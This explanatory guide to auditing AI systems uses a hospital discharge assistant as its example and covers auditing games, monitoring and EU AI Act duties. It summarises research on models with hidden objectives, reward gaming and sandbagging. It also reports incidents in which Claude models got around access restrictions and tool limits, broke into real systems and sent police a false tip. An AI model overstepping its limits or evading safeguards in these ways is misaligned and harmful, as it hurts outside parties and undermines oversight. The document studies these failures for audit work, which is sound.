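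False alarms are less dangerous here, but they also distort the result. If an AI grader wrongly flags 2% of good drafts, it will flag about 12 of 600 even if the assistant makes no errors. A pharmacist can check those 12 fairly quickly. The pharmacist should also check a random sample of the drafts the grader passed, because errors the grader missed won't be among the flagged drafts.

### Can auditors find a planted flaw?

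So far the auditors have known what error to look for. A model may also have a fault that nobody has thought of, and no sample size guarantees that an auditor will notice it. To measure how good auditors are at finding such faults, researchers use auditing games, in which they plant a fault in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), three of four human teams detected a model's hidden objective of gaming its training rewards, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026). This is encouraging, but with four teams, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer.

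AI auditors can repeat an audit because each run starts afresh. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, an AI agent investigated the model from the Marks study. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that read its internal workings. Working alone, the agent found the model's hidden goal in 13% of runs, partly because it often fixated on early guesses. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too favourable because Anthropic had used the same model while developing the agent.

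Anthropic built two other agents. One wrote tests for a named behaviour, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished a model with the behaviour from one without it. The other held hundreds of conversations with each model and surfaced seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested auditing agents on a wider range of targets. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or favouring one country's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The auditing agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. It then submitted ten guesses, and one correct guess counted as a success.

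With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, a second model that wrote many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the target. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. A stronger agent might do better, but the scoring was already generous. A hospital given a list of ten possible faults, only one of them real, would still have to work out which one it was.

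In AuditBench, tools that read a model's internals helped less than the best prompting tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, had better results with a newer tool that translates a model's internal state into text. Using it, their agents could find the root cause of the behaviour of a version of the model from the Marks study without seeing its training data. But the tool did not significantly increase the number of individual quirks they found, and the result comes from only one model. It is too early to conclude that reading internals generally makes audits more reliable.

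### False alarms

Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless model. Success rates mean little without false alarm rates, because an auditor who flags every model will never miss a flawed one.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) included harmless models alongside models that were sandbagging, or concealing their ability during a test. A team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. After up to 160 person-hours, the team had classified one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it got two of five right, still slightly worse than tossing a coin. According to the AI Security Institute's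 *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the more promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game played in January 2026 with five models, three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two harmless. One Anthropic researcher, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

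The difference probably comes more from the targets than from the auditors. The saboteurs did not try to hide, while the opposing team in Taylor's game worked to mislead the auditors and gave the harmless models odd habits that looked suspicious. Passing an audit like Anthropic's is therefore good evidence against open sabotage but much weaker evidence against a concealed problem.

The agent's reports and average scores identified only one of Anthropic's three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost it when combining about 2,100 of them. The researcher found this evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for worrying behaviour. Auditors should therefore always read the worst cases themselves.

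Egler and colleagues measured false alarms more systematically. They retrained eight models to be harmful and five for harmless purposes, then had an agent audit each one 20 times. The agent could inspect the retraining data and query the models before and after retraining, and it gave each model a risk score from 0 to 10. With all its tools, it detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%. When it could only query the models, it detected 1.4%.

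The 56.2% detection rate is less reliable than it seems. The 1% false alarm rate means one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to avoid that false alarm, detection fell to 6.2%. The 100 audits also covered only five models, so they are not 100 independent pieces of evidence.

Still, the figures give an idea of how much a pass would lower the risk. If one retrained model in 100 is harmful and the agent audits 10,000 of them, it catches about 56 of the 100 harmful models and passes the other 44. It also wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 harmless models, so only about 36% of its alarms are correct. About 0.45% of the models that pass are harmful, compared with 1% before the audit. A pass therefore roughly halves the risk, which is useful but far from proof of safety.

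Planted flaws may also be a poor guide to natural ones. Researchers usually plant them with narrow training, which can leave obvious traces. *Diff Mining* (2026) cites an argument that such models are unrealistically easy to detect, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether tools that help find planted behaviours would also help with natural ones. Other planted flaws may be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that only seven of 13 smaller models released with AuditBench clearly showed their planted behaviour, judged by criteria fixed in advance. This doesn't overturn the main AuditBench results, which come from larger models that all showed their planted behaviour more than the original model did. But researchers should confirm that a flaw is present before they blame an auditor for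 missing it.

### People and AI auditing together

The Anthropic game relied on one expert. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 university students to try to make an AI shopping assistant fail, for example by getting it to give unsafe advice or invent a product's specifications. Most of the students had never done this kind of testing. Each worked for 12 minutes with AI tools and 12 minutes without them, and about half started with the tools. The tools suggested test prompts, flagged possible failures and drafted reports.

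With AI help, the average share of attempts in which a student found a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%. Thirty students improved, six did worse, and 35 found no failures either way. Students also tried more strategies, 3.3 on average instead of 2.5. AI therefore made individual students more thorough, but it didn't widen the group's coverage, because together they had already covered every strategy and type of failure without it.

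The suggestions most helped students who had no idea where to start. Some other students said they began to copy the style of the AI's prompts, which could narrow an audit if everyone uses the same tool.

The results were more worrying when the students had to judge what they had found. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 assisted turns, but Park and colleagues counted only 51 attempts as successful, which suggests that it raised many false alarms. Some students complained about this, but students still recorded the same type of failure as the AI in 264 of the 275 flagged turns. They also submitted 150 of the 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

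Professional auditors have more reason to be careful than students in a 12-minute exercise, so they might well edit more. But the hospital's clinicians, also professionals, used "confirm all" on most summaries, and an auditor with 600 drafts to read faces a similar temptation.

In interviews, four practitioners who evaluate AI systems wanted to know what the audit had covered, how each finding came about, and whether the same attack would still work after a fix. They also wanted evidence that the auditing tools were reliable. The dashboard they tried during the interviews already showed failed attempts alongside successful ones, which helps distinguish three successful attacks in ten attempts from three in a thousand.

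The hospital could use AI to pick out suspicious drafts, but each clinician should record a verdict before seeing the AI's. Otherwise the two verdicts are not independent, and their agreement is only weak evidence that either is right. The auditors should also keep the suspicious drafts separate from the random sample, because drafts chosen for looking wrong can't be used to estimate how often the assistant makes mistakes.

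## What should be monitored after release, and when is a new audit needed?

The hospital's auditors checked 600 drafts before release. In use, the assistant writes 10,000 a month for a changing mix of patients, and the vendor may replace its underlying model. The hospital therefore has to keep monitoring the assistant and decide in advance what would require a new audit.

The operator monitors the system continuously, and the auditor checks that the monitoring covers every place the system runs, that it would detect the faults it should, and that someone acts on the alerts. The auditor can't establish this by reading the monitoring policy. The hospital's auditors could feed a test copy of the assistant 20 records that have caused wrong doses before, count the alerts, and time the response. They could also take ten complaints from the office that deals with patients and look for each one in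 the monitoring team's records. If only six are there, the monitoring has a gap that the team could not find from its own reports.

Automated audits still need this kind of check. Gomez and colleagues note that automated audit tools need oversight themselves, which could lead to an "infinite regress". A person can end the regress by planting a fault and seeing whether the tools find it.

### What to monitor

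Each of the signals below can reveal a problem, but each can also mislead.

| Signal | What it can reveal at the hospital | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Output errors | Drafts contain more wrong doses than they did at release | Reviewers find mainly the errors they look for |
| Refusals | The assistant won't summarise some cases, such as overdoses, so staff write those letters in a hurry | A low number may mean that it guesses when it should decline |
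| Misuse | Staff ask it for treatment advice, which the hospital never approved | People may move their misuse to a tool that keeps no logs |
| Complaints | Family doctors report errors that got past the clinician | Most people who receive a wrong dose don't know it is wrong |
| Human overrides | Clinicians correct or discard more drafts | A fall may mean better drafts or less checking |
| Changes in users or inputs | A new ward joins, or staff start to paste in scanned letters | A good average can hide a small group with bad results |
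| Vendor model updates | The tests before release concerned a different model | The product keeps its name, and the vendor may not announce small updates |
| Actions taken by agents | The system sends, books or deletes something by itself | An action can do harm without breaking any instruction |

The hospital can detect an unannounced model update by running the same 50 old records through the assistant every night. It should compare the doses, not the wording, because the wording will vary even without an update. The last signal hardly matters while the assistant only writes drafts, but it would become the most important one if the builder let the assistant send summaries itself.

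Medical device makers have done such monitoring for years, and the EU's guidance for them is a useful model whether or not the assistant is a device. According to RAPS's *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations*, the manufacturer's plan should specify what it will monitor, how often and by what methods. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-10*, a consultancy's summary of the same guidance, adds that manufacturers should tie thresholds to their risk management and look for significant increases in minor incidents. Under the guidance, manufacturers cannot simply wait for complaints. For the hospital, a minor incident would be a wrong dose that a clinician corrected before signing. These incidents are much more common than injuries, so a worsening trend shows up in them sooner.

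### Why an audit conclusion expires

An audit conclusion applies to a particular version of a system, used by particular people on particular records. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors state the assumptions and validity conditions for their findings, and that a finding should lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. The hospital's auditors might conclude that the assistant, running version 4.1 of the model, reliably copies doses from typed records on six named wards. If the vendor moved to version 4.2, this conclusion would lapse the same day, even if nobody suspected a problem. The new version may still be safe, but nobody has good evidence about it yet.

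It makes sense to set the conditions for a new audit separately for each finding. If the auditors found that clinicians on night shifts sign without opening the record, a new model gives no reason to think they have stopped. But if the vendor updated the model every week, the conclusion about doses would be out of date most of the time. The hospital would then need either a contract that fixes the version for several months or a set of tests it can repeat within hours.

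Auditors can write conditions only for changes they anticipate, so Brundage and colleagues combine automated monitoring of software settings and the model's responses with periodic deep assessments and extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident. An unanticipated change may go unnoticed until the next periodic assessment, which is a good reason to hold these assessments on fixed dates even when monitoring has found no problem.

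### Annual, quarterly, ad hoc and continuous audits

Gomez and colleagues, who write about internal audit at leading AI developers, distinguish how often to revise the audit plan from how often to audit each area in it. Professional standards require auditors to redo the risk assessment behind the plan at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance recommends reviewing it every quarter. Risks can change within months. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work, so auditors still following a plan from August could have spent the winter on the wrong risks.

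How often each area is checked should depend on how quickly the evidence about it goes stale. Evidence about a model goes stale fastest, because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards and developers keep changing it. Access controls, logging and incident response change more slowly, and usually because someone has decided to change them. Committees and decision rights change least often. Gomez and colleagues match the types of audit to these areas.

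| Type of audit | Timing | Where it fits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual | Every year for high-risk areas, every two or three years for low-risk ones | Governance and stable system controls | Findings may be out of date months before the next audit |
| Semi-annual or quarterly | Two to four times a year | Models and the fastest-changing system controls, especially after a serious incident | Heavy demands on the audited teams |
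| Ad hoc | After an unexpected event, with results in six to eight weeks | Any layer | Limited assurance, and disruption for people already dealing with the event |
| Continuous | Automated checks all the time | System controls and some technical signals from the model | High initial cost, scarce skills and large amounts of sensitive data to protect |

Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a developer releases a major model about every 110 days. An annual model audit would therefore miss about two releases a year, while a quarterly one would roughly keep pace. But each audit adds considerable work: interviews, document requests and fixes to track, often for the same engineers. They warn of "assurance fatigue" and say that quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. Their recommendations are based on audit practice elsewhere, not on a comparison of how many failures each frequency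 catches, so they are a sensible starting point for the hospital.

Relying mostly on governance audits can leave technical failures undetected, even though these audits are the cheapest and their findings last longest. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it left known software weaknesses unpatched, and attackers exploited them. An annual review of the hospital's safety committee could similarly miss a broken dose check.

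The main weakness of ad hoc audits is that they are slow. In the six to eight weeks an audit takes, the assistant would write another 14,000 to 19,000 summaries. When the hospital decides what should trigger an audit, it therefore also has to decide whether the assistant may keep running until the results arrive.

### Monitoring and incident reporting under the EU AI Act

Articles 72 and 73 of the EU's AI Act cover both subjects for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must set up a monitoring system proportionate to the risks. It must actively collect and analyse data on the AI system's performance throughout its lifetime, and use the data to judge whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also analyse how the AI system interacts with others. The provider bases this monitoring on the post-market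 monitoring plan in its technical documentation. Companies that already monitor a product under other laws, such as those on medical devices, can add these elements to their existing plan.

The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the plan. The rules start to apply to the listed high-risk uses three months later, so many providers will have to write their plans without them.

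Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, according to the definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives these time limits:

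| Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The provider must report immediately once it has established that the system caused the incident or was reasonably likely to have done so, and in the case of a death, as soon as it suspects this. It can send an incomplete report first and the rest later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before telling the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is easy to break with generative AI, since a builder's natural reaction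 to a dangerous output is to rewrite the prompt at once. The authorities have seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

A deployer has to monitor the system's operation and inform the provider and the authorities of risks and incidents. The law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that, under the Commission's draft guidance of September 2025, a deployer that cannot reach the provider within 24 hours takes over the provider's reporting duties. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* lists the same two start dates for incident reporting as for event logging, in December 2027 and August 2028.

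If the hospital's assistant writes a wrong dose and a patient dies, the ten-day reporting limit in Article 73 would probably not apply. An assistant that is not a medical device is probably not high-risk, so Article 73 wouldn't cover it. If it is a high-risk device, paragraph 10 limits reporting under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law has its own system for reporting deaths and injuries. The hospital should therefore write its own deadline into its contract with the vendor, and 24 hours for a first notice would be reasonable.

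Another weakness of the time limits is that the 15 days begin only when a company becomes aware of an incident, which may take months if it monitors badly. Article 72 partly makes up for this by requiring providers to look for problems actively, but it sets no deadline for finding them.

### What Anthropic's monitoring missed

An incident at Anthropic shows how long detection can take. On 18 July 2026, in an automated test, the company's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to recall seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

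Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about the false tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The incident was one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes most of these cases as "persistence", in which a model that can't complete a task works around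 a restriction instead of stopping. It judged that the cases identified so far had "minimal real-world impact".

That judgement seems fair for the false tip, but Anthropic deserves little credit for the outcome, because the police website's spam filter stopped the tip. Several of the signals in the earlier table would have been useless here, since there was no customer to complain and no clinician to correct the text. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for broken instructions could have missed the tip. An alert for every form sent to an outside website would probably have caught it, but it would also have flagged many harmless forms.

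Anthropic had already learned that summer that a search can miss transcripts it should cover. In July it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts. Staff found them in August while gathering material to share with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January.

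Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious as these four. This is fairly strong evidence about break-ins, but a search for break-ins may miss a politely worded form. The August discovery is also a good argument for outside audits, because the list of transcripts was found to be incomplete only after a request for evidence. An auditor should start by comparing that list with an independent record of everything that ran.

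In OpenAI's September incident, the alert came quickly but the automatic shutdown didn't work, so auditors need to test detection and response separately. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic is right to confirm this before restoring access, and an outside auditor would be well placed to do the check.

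### Example triggers for the hospital

A change is major, and calls for a new audit, if it undermines the evidence behind the decision to release the assistant. A new model or a rewritten instruction about doses undermines that evidence, but a new colour for the "sign" button doesn't. The hospital could start with four triggers.

| Trigger | What the hospital does at once | What the auditors examine |
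|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model | Stays on the old version | Dose accuracy on past records, and any other test the change could affect |
| Clinicians correct a dose in 130 or more drafts in a month | Has a pharmacist check drafts from the wards with the most corrections | Whether the drafts, the records or the clinicians' habits have changed |
| One wrong dose leaves the hospital in a signed summary | Warns the recipient, saves all the evidence and suspends the assistant on that ward | Why the draft was wrong, and why nobody stopped it |
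| A ward wants to use the assistant for a new patient group, such as children | Keeps the assistant off there | A separate sample of that group's records |

The hospital can enforce the first trigger only if the vendor cooperates. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which amends the AI Act, will soon require the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The hospital should ask for the same in its contract with the vendor.

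The figure of 130 is based on the assumption that clinicians normally correct a dose in about 100 drafts a month. If corrections are independent, chance moves the monthly count by about 10 (the square root of 100) in either direction. With no real change, the count would reach 120 in about 3% of months and 130 in about 0.2%. If the true rate rose by half, the count would reach 130 in about 95% of months, but if it rose by a fifth, in only about 19%. Smaller rises are easier to detect in a three-month total. A quarterly limit of 350, against an expected 300, would detect a one-fifth rise about 70% of the time and still give very few false alarms.

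Corrections tend to come in clusters, for example when one ward has many in the same week, so real counts vary more than this. The hospital should adjust the limits once it has several months of its own data. It should also set a lower limit, perhaps 70. A sudden fall in corrections may mean the summaries contain fewer errors, but at a hospital where clinicians used "confirm all" on most summaries, it may also mean they have stopped checking.

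One serious incident is enough for a trigger, even though a single case says very little about the error rate. It shows that the assistant wrote a wrong dose and the clinician signed it, so both safeguards failed on the same patient. (How much this should change the hospital's estimate of the risk is a separate question.)

### False alarms and tired reviewers

Every extra signal adds false alarms. If the hospital checks eight signals every month, each with a 3% chance of a false alarm, it can expect nearly three unnecessary audits a year. With a higher alarm limit that reduces the chance to 0.2%, it can expect about one every five years. A sensible compromise is for the monitoring team to briefly review any signal that passes the lower limit, and to call in the auditors only if it passes the higher one.

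Alerts about individual drafts are harder to manage because serious errors are rare. Suppose software screens all 10,000 drafts in a month, and 10 of them contain a serious dose error. If it catches eight and wrongly flags 2% of the good drafts, clinicians get about 208 alerts, only one in 26 of them real. They will soon learn that most alerts are false. A stricter setting might catch only six errors but wrongly flag just 20 good drafts, so that nearly one alert in four is real. If tired clinicians act on half the alerts under the first setting and nearly all of them under the second, the stricter setting would stop almost six errors instead of four, even though it detects fewer.

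Software can also do some of the sorting. In Anthropic's large search, a first scan for signs of internet access reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those, which were still too many for a team of people to read. As with an AI grader, the hospital's pharmacist should still read a few random drafts that the software did not flag.

The hospital could test whether clinicians are getting tired by occasionally planting a draft with a wrong dose, provided the software blocks it from being sent. If clinicians catch 80% of these drafts in the spring and 60% in the autumn, the human check has weakened, even if the number of corrections hasn't changed. A drop of that size should also trigger a new audit.

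The monitoring team will want to raise any alarm limit that keeps interrupting its work, sometimes with good reason. The clinical safety committee should decide whether to raise it and record why, so that the auditors can later check whether the alarms were false.

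## How do audit findings change the risk assessment?

The hospital wrote its first risk assessment before anyone had used the discharge assistant. The hospital guessed that one draft in 1,000 would contain a serious error and that clinicians would catch 90% of these errors. At 10,000 drafts a month, that meant ten errors, one of which would leave the hospital in a signed summary. An audit can test such guesses and provide better estimates, and the risk assessment helps the auditors decide which guesses to test and how thoroughly.

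### Drawing the scope from a risk register

Internal auditors usually begin with a risk register, which lists what could go wrong and rates each risk by likelihood and impact. Gomez and colleagues sketch one for a leading AI developer. Theft of the model's parameters by a foreign state and misuse of the model for a catastrophic cyberattack each score 15, while misuse of an unreleased model inside the company scores 8. The register also records whether each risk is growing and when someone last assessed it. Three of the five risks have no assessment date, which would be a good reason to audit them early.

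The auditors then trace the steps by which a risk could turn into harm and identify the controls along the way. In the cyberattack example, the developer's tests should reveal the model's hacking ability before release, filters should block harmful answers, monitoring should detect misuse, and an incident team should contain it. The auditors could examine each of these controls. The sample audit plan allots 100 days to the capability tests in the first quarter, because the remaining risk is highest there and the other controls build on the results. It allots 100 days to the filters in the second quarter and 80 to incident response in the third.

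At the hospital, a wrong dose in the draft appears on the screen next to its source, and a clinician then checks it before signing. The auditors should test the clinician's check hardest because it is the last control and the assessors assume it removes nine errors in ten.

Gomez and colleagues recommend concentrating on the areas with the highest residual risk. This works well once the controls have been tested, but before then it can lead auditors to focus on the wrong areas. One uncaught error a month seems too small a risk to deserve much attention, but the hospital got that figure by assuming that the clinicians' check worked. In the banking approach of Bhattacharyya and colleagues, a model's inherent risk sets the minimum amount of checking, so an untested control can't lower that minimum. It seems sensible to plan by inherent risk until an audit has tested the controls, and by residual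 risk afterwards.

A register also can't direct anyone to a risk it leaves out. In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) note that auditors of machine learning rarely have a good collection of past incidents to work from. They propose asking what could go wrong at each step of the system's lifecycle, from defining the task to deployment. If the developers' tests seem badly chosen, the auditors devise others. The hospital's auditors could reserve a tenth of their time for subjects the register doesn't mention.

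### From a named risk to a grade

An auditor cannot test an entry such as "wrong dose" or "privacy leak" as it stands. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026), in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, count at least 74 classified lists of AI risks and complain that almost all of them only name the risks. Their own list, from the audit firm Eticas, has 70 kinds of risk in ten categories. For one risk, leakage of personal data, they show every step from naming it to grading it.

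An email address could leak if someone enters it into the model's context and the model later reveals it to another person. Three tests apply increasing pressure and measure the share of attempts in which the address appears in the output. GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, never revealed the address when the prompt contained no example of a leak, but it did so in 51% of attempts with one example and 84% with three.

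Fixed bands convert each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, and the three rates here score 1, 4 and 5. The worst severity determines the grade, which is E, the lowest. The problem is also labelled systemic because more than one test scored 3 or higher. Averaging the three rates, which gives 45%, would have hidden the most useful result, that the model's protection collapsed after a single example.

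The severity bands differ between mechanisms. If a model reveals personal data that it memorised in training, a rate of 30% is enough to reach the top band. For data that a user typed in, the threshold is 60%, because that user had some awareness of the exposure. The list also includes leaks from one customer to another, although Eticas has no test for these yet. The example is best read as a demonstration of the method, because the test results come from a published benchmark of an old model and Galdon Clavell and colleagues call the bands a first attempt.

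The hospital could borrow the method, but it should base its own bands on how many patients an error could reach and how badly it could hurt them. Under the existing bands, a wrong dose in 0.5% of drafts would probably rank low, even though it means 50 dangerous drafts a month. Galdon Clavell and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that a single leak may deserve a higher severity in a regulated setting.

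### The financial auditor's formula

Financial auditors have a formula for deciding how much to test:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a company's accounts would contain a serious error if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls fail to prevent or correct the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests miss it. Audit risk is therefore the chance that the accounts are seriously wrong and the auditor approves them anyway.

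Suppose the auditors accept an audit risk of 0.05 and put inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.125. If they find that the control doesn't work, control risk rises to 1, and they have to test more to bring detection risk down to 0.05 / (0.8 × 1) = 0.0625.

The hospital's auditors could apply this to the claim that fewer than one signed summary in 200 contains a serious error. The failed control lowers the acceptable detection risk from 0.125 to 0.0625. To reach the lower figure, the auditors would need to read about 553 signed summaries without finding a serious error, a third more than the 415 or so needed before.

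Audit risk is the chance that the auditors' opinion is wrong, which is different from the chance that the system causes harm. If auditors correctly report that an AI assistant used in patient care is dangerous, patients remain in danger until someone acts. A careless audit of a program that writes canteen menus could have a high audit risk even though the program poses hardly any risk of harm.

The product is only a rough guide because its inputs are mostly judgements and affect one another. For example, a hospital that is short of staff probably has messier records and more hurried clinicians, which raises both inherent and control risk. An optimistic guess can also remove the need for an audit. With an inherent risk of 0.1 and a control risk of 0.5, the formula permits a detection risk of 1, which means no testing.

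Even when audit risk is 5%, more than 5% of approvals can be wrong, and the share rises if a control fails. Suppose there are 100 companies like the one in the first calculation. The accounts of 40 are seriously wrong despite the controls, and the auditor misses an eighth of these, or five. If the auditor also approves the 60 sound companies, five of 65 approvals are wrong, or about 8%. When the control fails, 80 companies have seriously wrong accounts. The auditor tests more and misses only a sixteenth of them, which is again five, so audit risk stays at 5%. But only 20 companies are sound, so five of 25 approvals are wrong, or 20%.

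### From one uncaught error a month to 15

Suppose the hospital's auditors read 3,000 drafts and find 15 serious errors. They also plant wrong doses in 100 drafts, and clinicians catch 70 of them.

| | First assessment | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors per 1,000 drafts | 1 | 5 |
| Serious errors in 10,000 drafts (inherent risk) | 10 | 50 |
| Share that clinicians catch | 90% | 70% |
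| Errors left in signed summaries each month (residual risk) | 1 | 15 |

When the share of errors that clinicians catch drops from 90% to 70%, the share they miss triples, from 10% to 30%. Together with a fivefold rise in the error rate, this makes the residual risk 15 times as large as the hospital had assumed.

Before the audit, the board had set a tolerance of five uncaught errors a month. The auditors' estimates of the error rate and the share of errors caught are both uncertain, with 95% intervals of 2.8 to 8.2 errors per 1,000 drafts and 60% to 79%. About six errors a month would get through at the favourable ends of both intervals and about 33 at the unfavourable ends, so the assistant exceeds the tolerance across the whole range. If the auditors had found three errors in 600 drafts, they would also have estimated 15 uncaught errors a month, but the favourable end would have been about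 two, and the hospital couldn't have been sure that the assistant exceeded the tolerance.

The estimate also depends on where the auditors plant their errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 drafts concern patients who take ten or more drugs. These drafts contain 40 of the 50 real errors, and clinicians catch 65% of them. In the other 8,000 drafts, clinicians catch 90% of the remaining ten errors. They miss 14 errors in the drafts with long drug lists and one in the others, for a total of 15 a month. If the auditors had planted errors evenly across all drafts, they would have measured a catch rate of 85% and estimated only 7.5 uncaught errors a month. They should plant most of the errors in drafts with long drug lists, where most real errors occur.

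The hospital can stop using the assistant, restrict it or repair it. Stopping would eliminate the assistant's errors, but clinicians also make mistakes in summaries they write themselves. The hospital should find out how common those mistakes are before it treats stopping as the safe choice.

Restricting the assistant to about 3,300 drafts a month would reduce the expected number of uncaught errors to five, but each remaining patient would face the same risk as before. Excluding patients who take ten or more drugs is much better, because it leaves 8,000 drafts and only about one uncaught error a month.

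A repair can lower the error rate or raise the share of errors that clinicians catch. If clinicians still catch 70% of errors, the builder has to reduce the error rate to about 1.7 per 1,000. If the error rate stays at 5 per 1,000, clinicians have to catch 90%. Smaller improvements to both could also be enough. For example, at 3 errors per 1,000 and a catch rate of 85%, 4.5 errors a month would get through. But if the repair takes six weeks and the assistant stays unrestricted, about 20 more errors would get through before it is finished. The medical director should therefore restrict the assistant at once and lift the restriction only after a retest.

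The retest needs new drafts and newly planted errors, because the builder may have fixed only the cases that the auditors found. It also needs long drug lists, which the auditors can run through a test copy. Suppose they find five serious errors in 6,000 drafts, and clinicians catch 85 of 100 planted errors. The estimate falls to 1.25 uncaught errors a month, or about 4.6 at the unfavourable ends of both intervals, so the hospital can lift the restriction. Reading the 6,000 drafts takes 300 hours at three minutes each. A sample of 1,200 drafts with one error would have taken a fifth of the time and given the same estimate, but the figure at the unfavourable ends would have been about 11 a month.

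The board could instead raise its tolerance to 15. It should then have to explain in writing why it now accepts a number it rejected before the audit.

### Grading, closing and accepting

Readers of an audit report need to know which findings matter, and the simplest test is how a finding affects the decision. At the hospital, a finding could be critical if it takes the residual risk above the tolerance, significant if it casts real doubt on an important control or estimate, and minor otherwise. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses nearly the same scale, in which a critical issue is severe enough to make METR disagree with the developer's main conclusion.

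Each finding also needs an owner and a deadline. In a sample finding from Gomez and colleagues, the auditors rate the problem as medium, explain its impact and recommend a fix, and management responds with a due date and a responsible team. The hospital's list might begin like this:

| Finding | Grade | Owner | Deadline | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 15 uncaught errors a month, against a tolerance of 5 | Critical | Medical director | Restrict at once, repair in six weeks | A retest that stays below 5 even at the unfavourable ends |
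| "Confirm all" works before the user reaches the drug list | Significant | Head of IT | 30 days | Removal from the live version, and a higher catch rate |
| The user guide shows an old version of the screen | Minor | Training manager | Next quarter | A corrected guide |

When an owner reports that the work is done, auditors should check the result before closing the finding. Suppose the hospital has the builder remove the "confirm all" button so that clinicians will read the doses. An auditor can see in the live version that the button is gone, but if clinicians still catch only 70% of planted errors, the finding should stay open. If an owner misses a deadline, the auditors should tell the board rather than leave it to the owner.

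Closed findings go back into the risk register. Gomez and colleagues recommend using ratings from earlier audits to estimate current residual risk, so that the next audit plan is based on tested figures.

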